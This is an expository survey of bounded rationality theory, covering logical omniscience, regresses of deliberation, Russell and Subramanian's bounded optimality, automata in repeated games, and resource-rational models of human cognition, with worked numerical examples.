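Ruth's calculation breaks the rules of probability, which assume logical omniscience. Under those rules, she must give probability 1 to the right answer about whether the number is prime, like the person betting on a digit of π. B must then already be worth 13 to her if the number is prime, and 5 if it isn't, in which case she should take A. Checking wouldn't change her choice in either case, so its value is zero minus its cost. The same holds for any computation that only works out what follows from her knowledge, so an agent who fully obeyed the rules would never have a reason to think.

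The usual argument for the rules is that anyone who breaks them can end up accepting bets that are certain to lose money, like the forecaster whose beliefs in a dry day and in rain added up to 0.6. Suppose Ruth's number is prime, and she pays 0.5 for a ticket that pays 1 if it is not prime. She is certain to lose 0.5. In a 1967 reply to Savage, the philosopher Ian Hacking pointed out that only someone who has done the computation can see this. He proposed judging a person's probabilities by what is possible as far as that person knows, without assuming that they know everything their knowledge implies. By this standard, Ruth may give each answer a probability of 0.5 until she checks. The forecaster still fails the standard, because she can easily see that she will lose 0.4 whatever the weather.

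Lipman builds this idea into a model of choice. If an agent does not know what a fact implies, the model makes the implication depend on the state of the world, as the weather does in Ruth's umbrella problem. Some of these states are logically impossible, such as one in which a prime number is not prime. The agent rules them out by thinking, much as she would rule out rain by looking out of the window. *Decision Theory without Logical Omniscience* (Lipman, 1999) later showed that a theorist can derive such states from the agent's preferences under very weak conditions. This extends the approach of Savage's theorem to agents who are not logically omniscient.

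Hacking's standard allows Ruth to be uncertain, but it gives her little help in choosing a probability. Someone who has never considered whether 91 is prime could assign a probability of 0.5 or 0.001 to its being prime, and the value of checking depends heavily on which she picks.

*Logical Induction*, by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues (2016), sets a stricter standard. It describes a market in mathematical claims. Each day a reasoner posts prices between 0 and 1 for shares that pay 1 if a claim is true, while a separate process gradually proves more theorems. The prices are the reasoner's probabilities. They meet the standard if no trader using an efficient procedure can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

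Suppose that every day the reasoner prices the claim that a new, very remote digit of π is a 7. If her price is always 0.5 but only one in ten of these digits turns out to be a 7, a trader can sell her a share a day and make an average profit of 0.4 per share. To meet the standard, she eventually has to lower her price. If no efficient procedure can find a pattern in the digits, the price approaches 0.1. This supports the person in Savage's example, who treated all ten digits as equally likely.

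Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computable procedure can meet the standard, though theirs is far too slow to use. Their guarantee also applies only in the long run and doesn't limit how wrong a price might be on a particular day, whereas Ruth has only one number and one choice.

Caspar Oesterheld, Abram Demski and Vincent Conitzer extended the approach from beliefs to choices in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023). Their agent faces an endless series of decision problems, and in each one it picks an option and estimates the reward. It also considers hypotheses, which are efficient procedures that recommend an option and predict its reward. The agent must keep testing hypotheses that predict higher rewards than it estimates, and it can reject one only if the rewards fall short of the predictions. Its estimates must not be too high on average in the long run. The agent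 learns to value a gamble at its average reward when no efficient procedure can predict the outcome. If it repeatedly faced an unpredictable gamble that paid 13 half the time and 5 otherwise, it would come to value the gamble at 9.

This theory also needs a long series of decisions, and the agent has to learn from the results. The agent never stops testing, so the theory is a poor guide when a single bad test could be ruinous. Neither theory guarantees that one half is the right probability for Ruth's number. But both show how an agent can have good reasons for its probabilities before it has done the computation, and the value of a computation makes no sense without such probabilities.

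### A decision about every decision

Ruth has to think to find out that checking is worth up to 1.5, and she may not know how long the check will take. Suppose it is equally likely to take time worth 0.5 or 2.5. If she checks regardless, she gets an average of 11.5 − 1.5 = 10, which is no better than taking A immediately. If she first reads a manual to find out how long the check takes, she will check only if it is quick. She then gets 11 or 10 with equal probability, an average of 10.5, so reading the manual is worth up to 0.5. But she may not know how long the manual will take to read either.

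*Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality* (Thorstad 2022) illustrates the regress with someone deciding how much to save for retirement. In the basic problem, D₀, the options are amounts to save. The next problem, D₁, also includes procedures for choosing an amount, such as making a detailed budget. D₂ adds ways of choosing a procedure, D₃ adds ways of choosing among those, and so on without end.

Bales answered a similar regress by pointing out that act utilitarianism does not require people to deliberate before every act. It is less clear that type II rationality can use this reply, because it is itself a standard for deliberation. To judge whether someone deliberated as well as possible, we need to know what else she could have done, including all the ways she could have decided how to deliberate. If that list never ends, it isn't clear which decision problem she faced.

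Deciding what to examine can be harder than the original problem. Russell and Subramanian consider a chess program with a fixed time for each move. On their reading of Good, a type II rational program examines whichever sequence of positions leads it to the best move within that time. But finding this sequence may take far more computation than the program has time for. The program might also choose the best move by accident, since examining more positions could have led it to abandon that move. Good suggested a fairly simple way for a chess program to decide what to examine, but Russell and Subramanian consider it far from optimal.

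### Lipman's limit construction

Lipman wanted to know whether economists can assume, without contradiction, that people with limited rationality choose the best decision procedure. If people choose actions imperfectly because choosing well is difficult, it seems strange to assume that they choose procedures perfectly. He tried to build a model that includes every way the agent could think and all the agent's uncertainty about those options.

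1. Begin with the possible actions, and a set of states representing the agent's uncertainty about them. In Ruth's case, the actions are A and B, and the states are "prime" and "not prime".
2. Add every procedure for reducing that uncertainty. A procedure starts with an action or a computation. If it starts with a computation, it specifies what to do after each possible result, which may be an action or another computation.
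3. Add new states for the agent's uncertainty about these procedures, such as what they will cost. The agent's view of the earlier options stays the same.
4. Add every procedure for reducing the new uncertainty, and repeat.

The model is complete if this process reaches a fixed point, where the options include every way of reducing the agent's uncertainty and the states cover all her uncertainty about the options. Repeating the steps any finite number of times usually isn't enough, and even the combined result of infinitely many steps, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, is usually incomplete. That result omits, for example, a procedure that does a computation about the first set of states, then one about the second, and so on through all of them. No numbered step includes this procedure, because it uses computations from every step.

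Lipman therefore continues past the infinite series with transfinite numbers, which number the steps that come after infinitely many others. He proves that the process then always reaches a fixed point. The proof requires a limit on how many aspects of the agent's uncertainty a single computation can address. Without that limit, there would be more procedures than the states could describe, for the same reason that a set has more subsets than members.

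In Lipman's account, the theorist, not the agent, works through the infinite series in order to describe the agent's situation correctly. Once the model is complete, he argues, we have to assume that the agent chooses the option she thinks is best, since nothing else would explain her choice. On this view, an economist can assume that people choose the best procedure without assuming that their rationality is unlimited.

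But "best" here means best in the agent's own view, which Lipman accepts may be totally inaccurate. If Ruth takes A without checking because she wrongly believes the check would take all day, she has chosen optimally in his sense. The model therefore gives economists a consistent way to describe her choice, but no grounds for criticizing her for thinking too little. The proof also doesn't show how to construct the fixed point for a given person. And because no procedure in the model can resolve all uncertainty about itself, the agent always remains unsure about something.

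### Mongin's negative result

Mongin (2000), in *Does Optimization Imply Rationality?*, asks whether optimizing is still rational once the time and effort it takes are counted. He argues that an infinite regress is not enough to refute a theory, although the philosopher Gilbert Ryle had assumed it was. For example, game theorists often assume that each player knows the rules, knows that the others know them, knows that the others know this, and so on, and this regress is harmless. Mongin calls a regress of decisions harmless if the recommendation stops changing at some level, and vicious if it never does.

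Mongin then describes a firm whose only input is labour. Its best level of output depends on the wage, and it pays programmers that same wage to work out the best level. Suppose the optimal rule is "produce 100 units if wages are low and 60 if they are high". Mongin assumes that a rule costs more to carry out if it includes more distinct decisions.

Now suppose wages are low. The rule "always produce 100" gives the same output as the original rule and costs less, because it includes only one decision, so the firm should switch to it. But the advice to use "always produce 100" when wages are low and "always produce 60" when they are high also includes two decisions. At the next level, using "always produce 100" whatever the wage costs less, so the firm should replace this advice too. The same thing happens at every level, so under Mongin's assumption the regress is vicious unless the best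 output is the same at every wage. Thorstad notes that a procedure that always gives the same answer is usually irrational, because it ignores the evidence.

The result is less damaging than it sounds. If all rules with a single decision cost the same, the firm produces 100 units at every level of the regress when wages are low, even though the rule keeps changing. The cheaper rule also helps only someone who already knows that wages are low and that 100 is the best output at low wages. Similarly, on a clear, steady morning, "always leave the umbrella" takes less effort than looking at the sky and the barometer, but Omar has to look at them to know that the morning is clear and steady.

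Mongin acknowledges that his example is special because the wage affects the costs at every level, and that the regress could behave quite differently otherwise. He calls his case an argument, not an impossibility theorem. It works only if the burden of proof is on those who claim that optimizing is rational, rather than on their critics.

Mongin also answers the objection that people can think through only a few levels. He replies that people who optimize up to some level and no further may not really be optimizing. Others object that every decision principle leads to a regress. He agrees, but argues that some of these regresses are harmless. For example, a firm could optimize up to a certain level and follow a fixed rule above it. This might be very inefficient, but the recommendation would stop changing.

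### Stopping

In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster proposed that a person should decide at some level to stop deliberating and act. According to Thorstad, Elster proposed that she do this by satisficing, which means taking the first option that meets a preset standard. If Ruth wants an option worth at least 10, she can take A without considering whether to check the number.

Thorstad doubts that satisficing helps. Ruth has to set the acceptable level somehow, and if she had set it at 11, A would not have been good enough. She also has to decide in what order to consider the options and whether to change the level as she learns more. People often deliberate about these things too. And she can't be sure that acting without further deliberation will turn out satisfactorily. Thorstad agrees that people should sometimes act without deliberating about how to deliberate, but he thinks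 this is exactly what a solution to the regress has to establish.

His own reply is that each decision can be assessed separately, without first showing that the decision above it was rational. Choosing an option is rational if no other option has a higher expected utility, and deliberating in a certain way is rational if no other way of deliberating has a higher expected utility after its costs. Neither condition requires the agent to have deliberated about how to deliberate. (Thorstad calls this approach level separation.)

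It also limits how many problems an agent faces. A person faces a decision only if she has options in it, and most people can probably control their thinking only at the first few levels. Even someone who could deliberate at the twelfth level might rationally do nothing there, because deliberating would take too much effort and be too unreliable.

People may control their thinking without forming any beliefs about it. On a view that Thorstad describes as increasingly popular, they rely largely on feelings, such as a sense that an answer is right or that something is wrong with it. In experiments, people take longer over problems with a tempting wrong answer than over similar problems without one, and they report feeling less sure of their answers. These feelings could prompt someone to think again without calculating whether doing so is worthwhile.

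This reply answers the theoretical problem, but it doesn't give Ruth a method for deciding when to stop. She can still use expected utility to compare habits. Suppose she often faces a choice like the one between A and B, and checking reduces her utility by 0.5 four times in five and by 2 the rest of the time. If she always checks, she gets 11 when the reduction is 0.5 and 9.5 when it is 2, for an average of 10.7. If she gives up 0.3 each time to find out the reduction and then checks only when it is 0.5, she averages 10.5. If she never checks, she gets 10. Always checking is the best of these habits, and she can have it without comparing it with the others. Russell and Subramanian avoid the regress by applying this kind of comparison to an agent's whole program, an approach they call bounded optimality.

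## The best program for a given machine

Ruth compared three habits of checking numbers, but she could have considered many more. Bounded optimality extends her comparison to every program that an agent's machine can run. Russell and Subramanian arrive at it after finding three other notions of rationality either too demanding for a real agent or not demanding enough.

### From the best act to the best program

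A perfectly rational agent acts at every instant to maximize its expected utility, given what it has perceived so far. Its thinking takes no time, so in chess it would have the best move as soon as its opponent moved. No such agent exists outside trivial environments, because a real machine usually can't work out the best action before the next percept arrives.

A calculatively rational agent eventually arrives at the choice that was rational when it began to think. Such a chess program will find the right move, but it may take 10⁵⁰ times too long. Ruth would be calculatively rational if she stood in the hall until noon and then correctly concluded that she should have taken her umbrella at eight. Russell and Subramanian think that AI researchers had mostly pursued this property, designing programs that would be right given enough time and then looking for ways to speed them up. They suspected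 but could not prove that such designs are poor starting points for an agent that has to act on time.

Metalevel rationality takes computation time into account. For each decision, the agent finds the best combination of computations and action. This is Good's type II rationality again, and choosing the computations can be harder than the original problem. A chess program could avoid that work by using a simple rule for when to stop searching. But in some positions the rule will stop the search too early. These count as failures under a standard that applies to one decision at a time, because the rule's advantage appears only over many decisions.

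Russell and Subramanian therefore stopped looking for optimal actions or optimal computations and looked for optimal programs. Programs generate both, they point out, and "it is over programs that designers have control". An agent with machine M is bounded-optimal for a set of environments **E** if it runs the program

l_opt = argmax V(l, M, **E**),

where l ranges over all the programs that M can run, and "argmax" means the one that makes V largest. V(l, M, **E**) is the utility of what happens when M runs l, averaged over the environments according to their probabilities. Perfect rationality maximizes the same kind of average over all agent functions, including those that no program on M could implement.

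An agent function is feasible for a machine M if some program running on M implements it. Feasibility is a stronger condition than computability, which requires only that a program produce the right output eventually. The perfectly rational function is usually not feasible, but the function implemented by the best program for M always is. For example, a computer with eight megabytes of memory can hold any one of 2 to the power of 67 million programs. Most of them don't play legal chess, but at least one must have the best expected results under tournament rules.

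### A machine that can use one fact

Suppose Omar's machine can use either the sky or the barometer when he decides whether to take his umbrella, but not both. Earlier, his rule about clouds beat Ruth's method because her extra thought took effort. Here effort doesn't matter, because his machine can't run Ruth's program at all.

With four kinds of morning and two options, there are 2⁴ = 16 possible functions from mornings to choices. A machine that uses only one fact can produce six of them.

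| Program | Average utility |
|---|---|
| Take the umbrella if the sky is dark | 8.85 |
| Take it if the barometer is falling | 8.80 |
| Always take it | 8.00 |
| Always leave it | 7.75 |
| Take it if the barometer is steady | 6.95 |
| Take it if the sky is clear | 6.90 |

The function that expected utility theory prescribes scores 8.9, but this machine can't compute it. A program would have to check both the sky and the barometer, because the function leaves the umbrella behind only when the sky is clear and the barometer is steady. Omar's rule is therefore bounded-optimal, and tossing a coin to choose among the six programs wouldn't improve on it, because an average of their scores can't be higher than the best one.

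The table helps separate an agent's limits from its mistakes. Omar averages 0.05 less than the prescribed function because of his machine. If Ivy has the same machine and always takes her umbrella, she averages 0.85 less than Omar, and she could make up that difference by running a different program.

Omar's machine is limited in what it can express, not in how fast it works. Hüllermeier and colleagues see a similar limit in machine learning. A learner restricted to one class of prediction rules does best to choose the rule in that class with the lowest average error, even if a rule outside the class would predict some cases better. They consider this only a partial match for bounded optimality, which is usually about limited computation.

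### Sorting mail against the clock

Russell and Subramanian's main worked example is a machine that reads the postcode on each letter and sends the letter to a bin. If another letter arrives while the machine is still reading, it must immediately sort the current letter using its best answer so far or reject it. It doesn't know when the next letter will arrive.

The machine has several procedures for reading postcodes, each with a running time and an expected quality. A program is a list of procedures to run in order, and the machine acts on the answer from the best one it has finished. If the deadline is known, the best program is a single procedure, the most accurate one that will finish in time. If there is no deadline but each second of thinking reduces the value of the answer by the same amount, the best program is again a single procedure, the one with the highest quality after subtracting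 the loss from its running time.

A longer list can do better when the deadline is uncertain. Suppose a quick procedure takes 1 second and is right 60 per cent of the time, while a slow one takes 5 seconds and is right 90 per cent of the time. The next letter is equally likely to arrive at any moment within 10 seconds. A correctly sorted letter is worth 1, and any other is worth 0.

| Program | Expected value |
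|---|---|
| Slow procedure only | 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 |
| Quick procedure only | 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 |
| Quick procedure, then slow | 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.66 |

Running the quick procedure first delays the slow one by a second, but it gives the machine something to act on if the next letter comes early.

Russell and Subramanian simulated a sorter with forty neural networks, which are programs that learn to recognize patterns from examples. They assumed that slower networks were more accurate, with diminishing gains. At six letters a minute, the rate at which both did best, the best list scored about 7 per cent higher than the best single network on the same hardware. The list's advantage grew as arrival times became more variable. The size of the gain depends on the assumed accuracies. But the real sorter they based the example on used only one network, so its designers may have been able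 to improve it without new equipment.

### Allowing for a faster machine

A slightly faster processor could change which list is best, so results about strict bounded optimality may not carry over from one machine to another. Russell and Subramanian therefore define a looser property, asymptotic bounded optimality. A program l has this property if there is some constant k such that

V*(l, kM, n, **E**) ≥ V*(l′, M, n, **E**)

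for every rival program l′ and every n above some threshold. Here n measures how complex an environment is, V* is the lowest value a program gets in any environment of that complexity, and kM is a machine k times as fast as M. In other words, the program needs only a faster machine to do as well in the worst case as any other program does on the original one. Computer scientists allow themselves similar slack when they compare the speeds of algorithms and ignore constant factors.

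The slack allows us to construct a program that works for any deadline. It runs the best procedure for a deadline of 1 second, then the best for 2 seconds, then for 4, 8 and so on. Suppose the deadline turns out to be 5 seconds. The best procedure for 8 seconds is at least as good as the best for 5, and running all the procedures through that one takes 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 seconds. A machine four times as fast finishes them in 3.75 seconds, before the deadline. The same factor of four is enough for every deadline, as long as each procedure is optimal for its own deadline.

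If there is no deadline but the value of acting falls as the agent thinks, this program has no way to tell when to stop. Russell and Subramanian give it a target level of quality, much like the preset standard in satisficing, and somebody has to work out that target. A program can also meet the definition with a very large k, but an agent with ten seconds to act gains nothing from knowing that its program would be excellent on a machine a thousand times as fast.

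### Automata and the Prisoner's Dilemma

When two agents interact, the best program for one depends on which programs the other can run. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose a player's payoffs are as follows.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | 4 | 1 |

Each player gets 1 more by defecting, whatever the other does, although both would do better if both cooperated. Now suppose they play exactly 100 rounds. In the last round, neither has any future cooperation to protect, so both defect. Nothing they do in round 99 can change that, so both defect in round 99 too, and the same reasoning continues back to the first round. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. In every equilibrium between players without limits, both defect in all 100 rounds.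 Yet Neyman points out in *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata* that people in experiments manage some cooperation.

A player without limits can choose from an enormous set of strategies. Neyman remarks that the number of strategies for 100 rounds has more digits than there are letters in all the world's books. He restricts the players to strategies that a finite automaton can carry out. A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of states, and this number is its size. Its current state determines its action, and its next state depends on its current state and the other player's last action.

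An automaton with two states can cooperate until the other player defects and then defect forever. If both players use this automaton, each earns 300. A player could earn 301 by cooperating for 99 rounds and defecting in the last, but this requires at least 100 states. While the other player keeps cooperating, a smaller automaton must return to an earlier state by round 100, and from then on it repeats itself. So if it has not defected by round 99, it will not defect in round 100 either. Defecting for the first time in round 99 earns only 98 × 3 + 4 + 1 = 299, and defecting earlier earns less. So if both players are limited to between 2 and 99 states, cooperating throughout is an equilibrium.

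Neyman's theorem, from *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1985), covers much larger automata, including ones that can count to the last round. As Russell and Subramanian summarize it, an essentially cooperative equilibrium exists if each player's number of states is less than exponential in the number of rounds. The later *Finitely Repeated Games with Finite Automata* requires only one of the two players to have such a limit, provided that both can have at least as many states as there are rounds. Always defecting is still an equilibrium, so the theorem shows only that players who strictly maximize utility can cooperate when their machines are limited.

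A larger machine may give a player only a small advantage. In the game of matching pennies, one player wins if two coins show the same face and the other wins if they differ, so each player tries to be unpredictable. Neyman reports Ben-Porath's result that a player with a larger automaton gains almost nothing in the long run unless it is exponentially larger than the opponent's. With a large enough exponential advantage, the player can discover the opponent's pattern and win nearly every round.

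The effect of limiting memory also depends on the form the limit takes. A fixed limit makes cooperation possible in the game with a last round, but even a slight preference for smaller machines rules it out in the game without one, where cooperation would normally be easier. *Finite automata play the repeated prisoner's dilemma* (1986) studies this second case. Its players want the highest average payoff and, among the machines that achieve it, the one with the fewest states. If both players use the automaton with two states and always cooperate, neither ever uses the state for punishing defection, so each would switch to a machine without it. Each could then defect without being punished.

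### A price on information

To apply bounded optimality, we have to describe the agent's machine. In *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015), Ortega, Braun and colleagues instead represent all the agent's limits by a single number. They reject subtracting a penalty for thinking from utility and maximizing the result, because the agent would then have to decide how to decide, and so on without end.

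Their agent begins with a default policy, which gives each option x a probability Q(x) before any deliberation. Deliberation changes these probabilities to P(x). The agent's policy is the P that maximizes

Σ P(x) U(x) − (1/α) Σ P(x) log (P(x) / Q(x)).

The first sum is expected utility. The second measures how far P departs from the default, and is zero if they are the same. Each unit of departure subtracts 1/α from the expected utility, so a larger α means a smaller penalty. When α is close to zero, the agent keeps to its default, and as α grows, its choices approach those of a perfect maximizer. In the solution, P(x) is proportional to Q(x) × e^(αU(x)).

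Suppose one act has utility 1 and another has utility 0, the default gives each a probability of 0.5, and α is 2. The agent then chooses the better act with probability e² / (e² + 1), or about 0.88.

| Probability of the better act | Expected payoff | Information cost | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (the default) | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.16 | 0.72 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.65 |

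Always choosing the better act has a higher expected payoff, but the agent still errs 12 per cent of the time because eliminating those errors would take more computation than the extra payoff justifies. The default also matters. If it gave the better act a probability of 0.1, the agent would choose that act 45 per cent of the time.

The agent can behave this way without solving the problem. It can draw an option at random from the default, accept it with a probability that depends on its payoff, and draw again after a rejection. In the example, it always accepts the better act and accepts the worse one with probability e⁻², or about 0.14, so it ends up with the better act 88 per cent of the time, after fewer than two draws on average. Adding a million more options wouldn't lengthen the search if the mix of payoffs stayed the same. Ortega and colleagues compare this to satisficing, and they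 argue that it avoids the regress because only an outside observer describes the agent as trading payoff against information. But the agent needs to know the highest payoff available to set its acceptance probabilities, and the theory doesn't explain where a good default comes from.

The two accounts predict different mistakes. An agent that deliberates about the umbrella from scratch every morning, with even defaults and α = 2, will choose wrongly on about 27 per cent of clear, falling mornings, 12 per cent of dark, steady ones and 5 per cent of clear, steady ones, and almost never on dark, falling mornings, when the most is at stake. Omar is wrong on every clear, falling morning and on no others. Their average utilities are nearly the same, 8.83 for the deliberating agent before the information cost and 8.85 for Omar, so a record of their choices would distinguish them far better than their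 scores.

The information cost is easier to apply when nobody knows how the agent works, but harder to interpret. Ortega and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows exactly how it relates to running time and memory. An engineer choosing procedures for the mail sorter needs to know how many seconds each one takes, and α doesn't provide that.

### Finding the best program

Somebody or something still has to find the best program. Comparing six umbrella programs is easy, but nobody could compare every chess program that fits in eight megabytes. The regress seems to have moved from the agent to its designer, who must decide how to search for a program and for how long.

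Thorstad's reply to the regress applies here too, since a program can be the best one for a machine no matter how the designer found it. But Russell and Subramanian object to perfect rationality because nobody can achieve it, and they recommend bounded optimality because some program always achieves it. If no one can identify that program, designers are not much better off with bounded optimality than with perfect rationality.

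Russell and Subramanian answer the objection for simple cases. Forty procedures for reading postcodes can form about a trillion lists, even if each list must run from least to most accurate. Their method finds the best list without examining them all. They also show that a designer who doesn't know how accurate the procedures are can learn from past letters and, with high probability, build a list nearly as good as the best. They admit that strict bounded optimality is probably difficult to achieve with a wider range of programs.

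The search also doesn't need a designer. *The roots of rationality* lists six processes that adapt decisions to circumstances: thinking, learning, development, market selection, cultural evolution and genetic evolution. These take anywhere from seconds to millions of years, and most can improve a program without anyone comparing it with the alternatives. None is guaranteed to find the best program. A process that keeps only small improvements can get stuck, like the person who considered a new job and a new house separately.

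### Where the machine ends

Which program is best depends on what counts as the machine. Suppose Omar could build a dial that combines a light sensor with a barometer and shows "take" or "leave". With the dial, he would average 8.9. His rule about clouds is the best he can do if the machine is only his head, but he could do better if it also includes his workshop and a spare afternoon.

We can also draw the boundary more narrowly. If we say that Ivy is so set in her ways that her machine can only take the umbrella, her habit is bounded-optimal, because she has no other program to run. Taken far enough, this would make every agent optimal for a machine that can do only what the agent already does, and no agent could ever fall short of the standard.

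To avoid this, we need a reason for the boundary that doesn't depend on what the agent happens to do. We usually have one for computers, since an engineer can replace the program without changing the hardware. The line is less clear in people. If Ruth practises her arithmetic until it takes no effort, she may have learned a new program or improved her machine.

The type of machine matters as well as its size. *Perceptron versus automaton in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma* (2010) compares finite automata with perceptrons, a different kind of simple machine. Each can carry out some strategies that the other can't. The slack in asymptotic bounded optimality allows for a faster processor or more memory, but not for this kind of difference.

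The best program also depends on the environment. On the coast, where Omar's rule averages only 8.45, taking the umbrella whenever the barometer is falling averages 8.5. The barometer rule is the best program there that uses one fact. A designer who doesn't know where Omar will live should choose it only if she thinks he is more likely than not to live on the coast.

She could also assume too much about the environment. If she considered only one year of weather, the best program would be a list of 365 instructions that fitted that year's rain, if Omar's memory could hold it. He would never look at the sky, and the program would probably do badly in any other year. The set of environments therefore has to reflect what the designer doesn't know, and two reasonable designers may disagree about which environments to include.

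### Designers and agents

The utility function defines the designer's problem, not the agent's. The mail sorter, for example, has no preferences about where the letters go. Bounded optimality may therefore be a standard for people who build agents, not one that an agent could use to decide what to do. When Omar is at the door, he can choose whether to take the umbrella, but he can't choose to run the best program for his machine.

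Even a designer may have less control than the definition of bounded optimality suggests. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, describes recent AI systems that work out what to do while they run, though their designers did not list the possible behaviours beforehand. A program still generates these actions, so the definition applies. But a designer who chooses such a program knows much less about its agent function than one who arranges forty procedures for reading postcodes.

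Others do offer bounded optimality as a standard for agents. An essay on the website Edge calls it a better standard of rational action for real agents, including people, because deciding to pull a pedestrian out of the path of a car is of little use if the decision takes too long. People can also act as their own designers. Russell and Subramanian cite Daniel Dennett's example of a philosophy department that must choose a procedure for admitting PhD students. The department can revise its procedure between admissions rounds, and the best procedure may be neither elegant nor illuminating. Omar can likewise use a free evening to think about his rule instead of a particular morning.

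But a person can revise only some of her program in this way. Evolution and upbringing produced much of it before she had any say. We can use bounded optimality to measure how well the parts she can't change suit her circumstances, but not to advise her about them.

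## How people come close to the best choice

The parts of a person's program that she can't change may still work well, and many psychologists take this as a working assumption. If people are well adapted to their circumstances, a researcher who works out a good way to solve a problem also has an informed guess about how people solve it, which an experiment can test.

### Rational analysis and the effort of thought

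This assumption underlies John Anderson's rational analysis, the method that van Rooij and colleagues criticized for relying on intractable functions. Lieder and Griffiths (2020) explain in *Resource-rational analysis* that if the optimal behaviour doesn't match what people do, the researcher revises the assumptions about people's goals and environment and starts again.

Anderson applied the method to memory. *Reflections of the social environment in chimpanzee memory* explains that memory cannot keep everything equally ready for use, so it has to favor what a person is likely to need. In most environments, a name or fact that has come up often or recently is more likely to come up again. Anderson and Robert Milson therefore proposed that memory keeps such items the most ready for use, and that a person stops searching memory when the expected benefit of continuing no longer exceeds the effort.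 Their model correctly predicted how the speed and accuracy of recall depend on the frequency, recency and spacing of practice.

The rule for stopping already includes a cost of thinking, although rational analysis is meant to assume little about such things. Lieder and Griffiths put these costs at the centre of the method. In their resource-rational analysis, the best heuristic for a situation is the one that maximizes

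expected utility of the result − expected cost of running the heuristic,

out of all the heuristics that a human brain can run. The cost is whatever else the person could have done with the same time and mental resources. This is bounded optimality applied to one kind of decision at a time, and the method has five steps.

1. State the problem that the person faces and its ideal solution.
2. Assume which mental operations the person can use to approach that solution, and what each one costs.
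3. Find the procedure, built from those operations, that best balances accuracy against cost.
4. Compare its predictions with people's choices and with the time they take.
5. Where the predictions fail, revise the problem, the operations or the costs. Stop when the assumptions are realistic enough.

The researcher, not the person in the experiment, carries out the third step. Lieder and Griffiths think that evolution, learning and childhood development have already given us good heuristics for most of our decisions, so we only have to use them.

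*How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* objects that this only moves the difficulty from the mind to evolution. It defines the problem evolution would have to solve to equip people in this way, and proves that this problem is intractable too. The proof weakens any argument that people's heuristics must be nearly optimal because evolution selected them. Experiments are still needed to find out how good those heuristics are.

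### Deciding from a few samples

Suppose someone can bet repeatedly for or against an event with a probability of 0.7. She wins 1 if she is right and nothing if she is wrong. Her best choice is to bet on the event every time, which wins 70 per cent of the bets.

Now suppose she can't work out the probability, but she can imagine how things might turn out, and the event happens in 70 per cent of the outcomes she imagines. Each imagined outcome is a sample. If she backs whatever a single sample shows, she backs the event 70 per cent of the time and wins 70 per cent of those bets. She bets against it the other 30 per cent of the time and wins 30 per cent of those. Altogether she wins

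0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58.

If she draws three samples and follows the majority, she bets on the event with probability 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784. Her chance of winning is then 0.784 × 0.7 + 0.216 × 0.3, or about 61 per cent. The first sample raises her chance by 8 percentage points over tossing a coin, and the next two together add about 3.

Samples also take time. Suppose she bets over and over, each bet takes 10 seconds to place, and each sample takes 1 second.

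| Samples per bet | Bets won | Bets per hour | Wins per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (guessing) | 50% | 360 | 180 |
| 1 | 58% | 327 | 190 |
| 3 | 61% | 277 | 170 |
| 5 | 63% | 240 | 152 |

One sample is best. She loses some bets that she could have won by thinking longer, but she more than makes up for them by placing more bets.

Vul, Goodman and colleagues (2014) calculated in *One and Done?* how far this result extends. Because a person does not know in advance how predictable an event will be, they treated every probability as equally likely. A perfect chooser would then be right 75 per cent of the time, someone who follows one sample about 67 per cent, and a guesser 50 per cent. When a wrong choice loses as much as a right one gains, one sample is best as long as acting takes less than about ten times as long as sampling. If errors lose nothing and a sample takes as long as the action,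 guessing is best.

More efficient ways of sampling, such as stopping early when the first few samples agree, gave almost the same best number of samples. One sample was also best over a wide range of sampling times, even with as many as 32 options. For decisions along a scale, such as where to aim, the best number depends on how hard the task is. Vul and colleagues compare this to throwing a ball of paper into a bin. Careful aim is worthwhile when the bin is across the room, but not when it is an inch below the thrower's hand or on the street below the Empire State Building.

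Some evidence that people decide this way comes from comparing individuals with averages. In one experiment that Vul and colleagues describe, more than a hundred people learned to sort objects into two categories and then classified seven new ones. The proportion who put each object in a given category almost exactly matched the prediction for an ideal reasoner who weighed every possible sorting rule by its probability. But individuals answered as if each of them had picked only one rule, or a few, with more probable rules picked more often.

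Predictions about everyday quantities show the same pattern. Researchers asked people how long a cake would bake in total if it had already been in the oven for 45 minutes. The median answer was close to the ideal one. The spread of the answers also resembled the spread of possible baking times, as if each person had thought of one or two cakes.

If people sample because thinking takes effort, they should draw more samples when more is at stake. Vul and colleagues looked at 25 earlier experiments in which people repeatedly predicted which of two events would happen. In many experiments of this kind, people choose each event about as often as it occurs, as they would if they based each choice on one sample. Vul and colleagues used people's choices to estimate how many samples they had drawn. These estimates had a correlation of 0.61 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.28 to 0.81) with how much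 money people could gain by always choosing the likelier event.

This supports the theory, but nobody observed the samples, and the estimates assume that people were sampling. The 25 experiments also differed in many ways besides the money. People looking for a pattern in the sequence would also sometimes bet on the rarer event.

The theory also assumes that people can draw samples with the right probabilities, which can be hard. Dagum and Luby showed that estimating probabilities like the chance of rain given Ruth's thirty observations is NP-hard in general. If Ruth could always quickly imagine weather that fitted her observations, with each possibility turning up as often as it should, she could estimate that chance by counting, so drawing the samples must be hard in general too. For large problems, a realistic account therefore has to explain how people manage with samples that are only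 roughly right.

### Adjusting a first guess

One way to get such samples is to start from a first guess and improve it. In the model that Lieder and Griffiths describe, a person thinks of a small change to her current idea, accepts or rejects it, then thinks of another. The rule for accepting changes ensures that, with enough time, her ideas turn up with the right probabilities. If she stops early, her answer is likely to be too close to her first guess.

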